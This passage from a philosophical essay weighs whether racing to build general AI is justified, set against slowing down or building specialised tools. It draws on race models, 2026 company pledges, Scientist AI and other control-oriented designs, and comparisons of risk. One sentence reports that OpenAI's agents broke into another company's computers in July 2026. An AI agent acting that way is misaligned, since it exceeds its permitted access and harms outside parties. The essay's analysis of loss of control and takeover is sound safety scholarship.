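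By competing, the careful developer also imposes some of the risk itself. It adds 2.5 percentage points of risk from its own system and removes 4 points from its rival's. If harm it causes counts more than 1.6 times as much as harm it prevents, competing is disproportionate. The right weight is probably close to one here, because competing lowers each person's own risk. But a developer who expects only a small safety advantage can't ignore the difference between causing harm and preventing it.

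This developer resembles the rescuer with the spikes, since it offers a less dangerous way of doing what someone else would otherwise do. But the rescuer's action removes the pedestrian's reason to throw his grenade, while a careful developer's entry doesn't stop its rivals and may make them go faster. If every developer took target-centred necessity seriously, all but the safest would withdraw, so the principle can't justify several companies that each claim to be the responsible one.

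Some of the benefits don't depend on finishing first. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, advise governments with more authority and set an example that competitors copy. These are probably better reasons for a careful developer to stay in the race than the hope of winning it. But they may only require the developer to stay close to the frontier, not to push it forward.

A developer might also disclaim responsibility for the risks that rivals take in response to its entry. Eggert offers some support for this with a case in which a villain threatens to cut off a man's arms, and if the man fights back, the villain's friends will cut off the arms of five other people. Eggert thinks he may still defend himself, because harm that other people wrongly cause counts much less against his defence. However, she discounts such harm whether it results from action or inaction.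 If a rival's recklessness counts for little when the developer's entry provokes it, it must also count for little when the developer stays out. The developer can reply that the rival's AI is the threat it wants to avert and so must count in full, but then the extra risk that its entry provokes must count in full too.

"Regardless" is therefore the most disputable word in Anthropic's argument, because developers' choices respond to one another. If each developer says that it can't stop because the others won't, together they are like Professor Procrastinate, who cites his own predictable failure as a reason not to accept the better plan. It would be unfair to blame one developer for the others' failure, but that developer shouldn't treat the failure as certain without trying to prevent it.

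### Why danger may not stop a race

It might seem that developers would slow down on their own once the danger became great enough. Tan argues that they may not, using a model of two states that are competing to deploy general AI. The first to deploy wins a prize worth *V*, pays a cost *I*, and faces a chance that the system is unsafe. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss *D*. If π is the chance that the system is safe and the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

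- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 unit, the prize is worth 5, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader loses 6.5 units on average and the follower loses 10, so each state prefers to lead even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the *suicide region*. With these numbers, a state would race for any prize above about 1.1, but it expects to gain only if the prize is above about 12.2. If we raise the loss from a catastrophe to 1,000, the threshold for racing stays at about 1.1, but the threshold for an expected gain rises to about 112.

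The result is worse when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan adds a *saviour premium*, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in safety, to the value of leading. With a catastrophe costing 100 units and deployment costing 1, a safety advantage of more than one percentage point would give a state reason to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both states may believe they have this advantage, though at least one must be wrong. Because the premium grows with *D*, the people most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry.

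This explains why someone might race, but it doesn't justify racing. In the example, neither state would lose anything if neither deployed. The follower loses 10 units only because the model assumes that the other state will deploy at the same point, with the same chance of safety, which amounts to assuming that AI is coming regardless. Tan notes that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) lets players choose, before a race begins, whether to cooperate. In that model, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default.

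Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question that default. They start with the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise them in three steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes by their value to one state.

| This state | Its rival | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
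| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

On the supporters' figures, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. It also makes safety research less useful, since a test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if its developers can stop. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Its rivals might steal its models, sabotage its data centres or be only slightly behind. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety research and enforce common rules.

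The last step makes the biggest difference. After the first two, racing is still at least as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Once cooperation is worth 5, holding back is better if the rival does the same, but racing is still better if it doesn't. If we take the numbers literally, holding back is the better choice whenever the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. A state that thinks its rival is less likely than that to hold back still has reason to race.

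They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no state faces such a rival, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. A state that races signals to its rival that racing is necessary, so predicting a race can help cause one. In 2025 they argued that a race to general AI had not begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries and laboratories. This is better evidence about states than about companies, which already had strong commercial reasons to compete.

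### Offers to slow down in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, and said it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026).

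This makes sense if we consider only Anthropic's options. A company with no lead gives up its influence by pausing, and may not delay dangerous AI by much. But if every company adopted the rule, nobody would pause when the race was close, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic could have avoided this by promising to pause if its main competitors did the same and let inspectors check. It would give up little by making this promise if the competitors refused, and each of Lazar's defenders can make the same kind of request.

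On 12 September, Dario Amodei came closer to making it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman's promise is some evidence that a careful company at the frontier can influence its competitors.

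The evaluators could help to verify an agreement, but they don't slow development themselves, and Anthropic kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's pauses in August and September also show that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for others.

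Governments could set binding rules for companies that don't trust one another. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for such rules on 9 September. A company that says competition prevents it from slowing down has good reason to support rules that bind its competitors too. But on 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China had also agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and their next exchange was due by November.

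Tan would expect little from voluntary offers, because they don't change the reasons for racing. He thinks inspections could calm a race while everyone is far from success, but might provoke a final sprint if they revealed that one side was close. He therefore proposes combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize. In his model, if the leader and the follower would each get half, neither has any reason to deploy first.

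Public offers still affect what a company can claim is necessary. Before September, each company could say it had little reason to expect restraint from the others. Now Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company have each heard the leaders of the other two endorse a slower pace. They resemble A and B in Lazar's example more than C, although a public endorsement is weaker evidence than a commitment that outsiders can check. None of them has to stop unilaterally, since competing may still be safer than staying out if talks fail. But they should propose terms and answer one another's proposals, as Eggert's pedestrian should shout to the rescuer.

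On the earlier numbers, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 8.5 per cent to 3 per cent if both developers slowed down, so even a one-in-ten chance of agreement would reduce the expected risk by about 0.55 percentage points. A month's delay would do as much harm as adding about 0.06 points of risk, on the optimistic assumption that AI would eventually prevent every death, and counting all deaths equally. Talks would therefore be worthwhile even if all work stopped for a month to hold them, provided that no third developer overtook the two during the pause. Companies can also negotiate without stopping work.

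An agreement to slow down can still be useful if one company refuses to join. If that company is a year behind, the leaders can probably slow down for several months without losing their lead, and use the time for safety research. If it is level with them, slowing down would give the lead to whichever developer was least willing to wait, and each leader could again argue that competing was safer. How far an agreement lets developers slow down depends on who joins, how far behind the others are, and whether anyone can check compliance.

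## Could specialised AI reduce the same risks with less danger?

Developers who agreed to slow down would still want to cure diseases and prevent pandemics, so it matters what they could build in the meantime. Several researchers have proposed AI that is less general, or less able to act on its own, than the systems the leading companies are building. If such AI gave most of the same protection at much less risk, general AI might avert too little extra harm to justify its extra danger.

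### Tools instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the abilities of a superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each built for a task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any part of it having wide-ranging goals. Most writers on AI risk at the time instead pictured superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler's collection as a whole would still be general, so he was proposing a safer way to organise general AI rather than an alternative to it.

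AI developed differently in that GPT-2, which OpenAI announced the following month, led to general models that can each translate, summarise and write code. Companies still adapt these models to particular tasks, much as Drexler expected, but they can also turn them into agents fairly easily. He had warned that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They claim that most of the danger of losing control of an AI depends on its having all three, so removing any one should remove most of that danger. Specialised AI limits intelligence, so a model that knows only chemistry probably could not plan a takeover. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, would know about every field but would have no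 goals and could only answer questions.

A Scientist AI would have two components. One would generate theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and only one implies that an experiment is dangerous. An ordinary model might rely only on the reassuring theory, but a Scientist AI should report a 50 per cent chance of danger.

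Several features are meant to stop it from becoming an agent. It would have no memory of earlier questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. People could tell it to assume that nobody would ever see its answer, which would remove any reason to choose a prediction for its effect on the world. Scientists could ask it which experiments would best distinguish between competing theories, then run them themselves. Developers could use it to check other AI systems' proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

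A working Scientist AI would be general rather than specialised AI. If it could give us the protection we want, we might need general AI but not general agents. However, Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan, not a finished system. Researchers had tried the methods it relies on only with theories short enough for fairly small models to generate. The short-term version adapts a frontier model, so it depends on companies having already built one.

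In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a legal ban on building AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these features. His chapter *Engineering the future* gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but is narrow and easy to control. He doesn't claim that such tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw and general agents to a pet tiger. Developers of autonomous tools would have to state the probability of a failure and give people a reason to believe the figure. Mathematical proof might one day provide that reason, but so far it works only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

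*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, recommends speeding up particular uses of AI, such as detecting dangerous viruses, protecting AI companies from theft, and negotiating and verifying treaties. Even a few months could matter if they allowed a defence to arrive before the danger it was designed for. Speeding up a defence doesn't require others to agree, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually does. But Forethought expects these tools to build on progress in general AI, so they would supplement general AI more than replace it.

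### Proteins and asteroids

The best-known specialised system is AlphaFold, built by Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind. It predicts the shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. In July 2022, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous half-century.

Other systems design new proteins. In January 2025, Susana Vázquez Torres, David Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had designed proteins to block some of the toxins in the venom of cobras and related snakes. When they gave mice a lethal dose of toxin, 80 to 100 per cent of those treated survived, depending on the toxin and the dose. Later that year, the company Chai Discovery said it had found antibodies for half of 52 targets by testing no more than 20 of its system's designs for each. It said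 about 16 per cent of the designs bound their targets, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier computational methods. These are the company's own figures, and an antibody that binds its target still needs much more development and testing before it can become a medicine.

Better design also speeds up only part of a pandemic response. Moderna finalised the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic code in January 2020. Testing the vaccine and making enough of it took most of the eleven months before American regulators authorised it. General AI would face the same delays unless it could shorten trials or build factories faster.

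Asteroids are an easier problem. Astronomers find them with software that picks out moving points of light in large numbers of images. In 2024, the Asteroid Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that its software had found 27,500 likely new asteroids in old photographs. In June 2025, the Rubin Observatory in Chile announced that it had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of observing, including seven near-Earth asteroids, none of them dangerous. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres, which could destroy a city.

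In September 2022, NASA also showed that it could move an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. Software steered the spacecraft without human help for the last four hours, but it doesn't raise concerns about AI takeover because all it could do was hit Dimorphos.

Some of this software is too simple for most people to call it AI, which is relevant to Uniacke's question of whether countering a threat requires AI at all. General AI could also do very little to reduce this risk, because it is already so small. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. If general AI had even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would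 add as much risk as it could remove by preventing every such impact.

### Can people misuse specialised tools?

People can use a tool for designing medicines to design poisons. Drexler expected AI services to help people with bad intentions, and Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened.

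Specialised AI for biology can be dangerous too. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using a model trained on genetic sequences to design about 300 viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. The model's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of its training data, but other developers might include them.

In October, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* on a test of the software that DNA companies use to check orders. They used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, on computers only, and found that the software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, though the update helps only when companies check their orders.

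Specialised tools therefore carry some risk, and a fair comparison has to include it. But people can misuse general AI too. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A general model can also explain to a beginner how to run a protein-design tool, so some of the danger from specialised tools comes from combining them with general AI. General agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which no protein-design model has done.

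The best precaution is probably to control access to the most dangerous tools. Keep The Future Human recommends strict limits on what developers release publicly, because people who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. It concludes that tools are probably manageable while they remain about as powerful as the most advanced systems of early 2025. Developers have since built much more powerful systems, so that conclusion no longer covers the most capable ones, even when people use them only as tools.

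### Do they only buy time?

Bengio and colleagues say that AI specialised in one field of science "might be sufficient (for now)". They also think that humanity may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. Some supporters of general AI argue that better vaccines and screening only postpone disaster, because new weapons will keep appearing, whereas a superintelligence that shared our values could protect us permanently.

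The argument about rogue AI holds only if someone will build a rogue superintelligence anyway. The argument about permanent protection is stronger, but it supports building general AI eventually rather than soon.

Using specialised tools to gain time before building general AI can be very valuable. In the earlier example, the best plan was to wait about 15 years, which gave humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving the century. If specialised tools halved the other dangers, the best plan would be to wait about 22 years, and the chance of survival would be about 97 per cent, even after subtracting 0.2 percentage points for the danger of the tools themselves.

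Aguirre goes too far when he says that almost everyone will still get the rewards of general AI if we wait until it is safe. If it would eventually prevent all deaths, about 8 per cent of the people now alive would die because of a ten-year delay. He accepts that slower cures are "a real cost", which specialised AI reduces if it finds some of the cures sooner.

A more practical worry is that people may waste the time. Governments have recently cut disease surveillance and vaccine research, and a tool that designs vaccines is of little use if nobody pays to test or make them. Defenders of specialised AI therefore can't assume that people will use it well, just as defenders of general AI can't assume that someone will use it against pandemics.

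### What if general AI is better at everything?

General models have already overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35, enough for gold.

The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). This suggests that a general model can help researchers, but we can't conclude much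 from it about whether one could replace specialised tools or the researchers themselves.

Supporters of general AI could reasonably expect the gap in biology to close too. Even so, an option that does a task better isn't always necessary, because the improvement may not be worth the extra danger. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that developers could keep some of the advantage by using a general model without goals to train a specialised one, which would inherit some of its skill but know only about, say, chemistry. But they would have to build the general model first, so this would mainly limit what other people could do with it.

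Billions of dollars' worth of general models are also already in use, and specialised AI can now be combined with them. A general model can run AlphaFold much as a biologist does and help its user interpret the results. We therefore have to compare a more powerful successor with today's general models and specialised AI together. The better today's general models are, the more they can do against pandemics and other dangers, and the less a riskier successor can add.

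### Who would pay for it?

Companies may not build enough specialised AI even if it is the better option. They can sell a general model to lawyers, programmers and students at once, while few customers want to buy protection against a pandemic that may never happen. An agent that could make money with little supervision would be valuable to its owner even if it benefited no one else.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' combined plans for capital spending. The American vaccine projects that the government began winding down in 2025 were worth almost $500 million, less than a thousandth of that $725 billion. The comparison is rough, because the companies aren't spending all this money on general AI, and specialised models can run in the same data centres.

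Profit is a good reason to expect developers to build general AI, but it doesn't show that we need it, because a safer option can be available even if it would earn less. Governments could also pay for specialised AI. Aguirre wants the United States to replace its race for general AI with an Apollo-scale programme to develop systems that people can control and trust. Forethought thinks that extra money and talent might bring the most profitable uses of AI forward by only a few weeks or months, but could speed up less profitable ones by many months or even years.

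### Comparing the two

Suppose specialised AI would add a little extinction risk and remove a fair amount, while general AI would add more and remove more. The figures below are invented and are in percentage points.

| Option | Risk it adds | Other danger it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised AI | 0.2 | 2 |
| General AI | 1 | 4 |

General AI adds 0.8 points more risk than specialised AI but also removes 2 points more, so it passes Lazar's test if all harm counts equally. However, harm to people who aren't liable may count for more when we cause it than when we fail to prevent it. General AI stops being necessary once harm we cause counts more than 2.5 times as much as harm we prevent, though it remains better than doing nothing until harm we cause counts four times as much.

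If general AI added 5 points of risk instead of 1, it would fail even without any extra weight. It would add 4.8 points more risk than specialised AI but remove only 2 points more, and would be worse than doing nothing. The next table gives the most risk that general AI could add and still pass each comparison.

| Weight of harm caused, relative to harm averted | To be better than doing nothing | To be necessary, given specialised AI |
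|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 2.2 points |
| 2.5 | 1.6 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

In the range between the last two columns, general AI looks justified only if the comparison leaves out specialised AI. If harm we cause and harm we avert count equally, general AI that added 3 points of risk would leave us safer than doing nothing, but less safe than specialised AI would.

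General AI is also harder to justify if we adopt other defences first. If people already use the specialised tools, the 0.2 points they add remain whether or not anyone builds general AI. General AI would then add 1 point and remove only the other 2, assuming that it removes the same dangers as the specialised tools and some others. It would be necessary only up to a weight of 2, instead of 2.5.

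The verdict depends most on how likely general AI is to cause a catastrophe. At Aaronson's 2 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, general AI would pass only if we weighted harm we cause at most about 1.1 times as heavily as harm we avert. If the risk is 10 per cent or more, as Häggström fears, it would fail at any reasonable weighting. A developer who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion, since general AI would then add less risk than specialised AI.

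The case for general AI also depends on how risky specialised tools are. If misuse raised that risk from 0.2 points to 1, general AI would remove twice as much danger as those tools while adding no more risk than they do. Careless release of biological design tools would therefore strengthen that case, provided that general AI didn't make the tools even more dangerous.

The case for general AI also depends on how much danger would remain that only general AI could remove. If specialised AI removed 3 points instead of 2, general AI would be necessary only up to a weight of 1.25. The amount probably varies by threat. Specialised tools already do well against asteroids and could help a lot with pandemics, but they can do much less about war, which depends on what governments decide. Forethought hopes that tools for negotiating and verifying treaties would help. General AI might help more, but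 a race to build it might also cause a war.

Governments could learn more about this without taking a large risk by paying for better screening, surveillance and vaccine design, and seeing how quickly these detect and contain the next outbreak. They have no comparably safe way to find out how likely general AI is to kill everyone.
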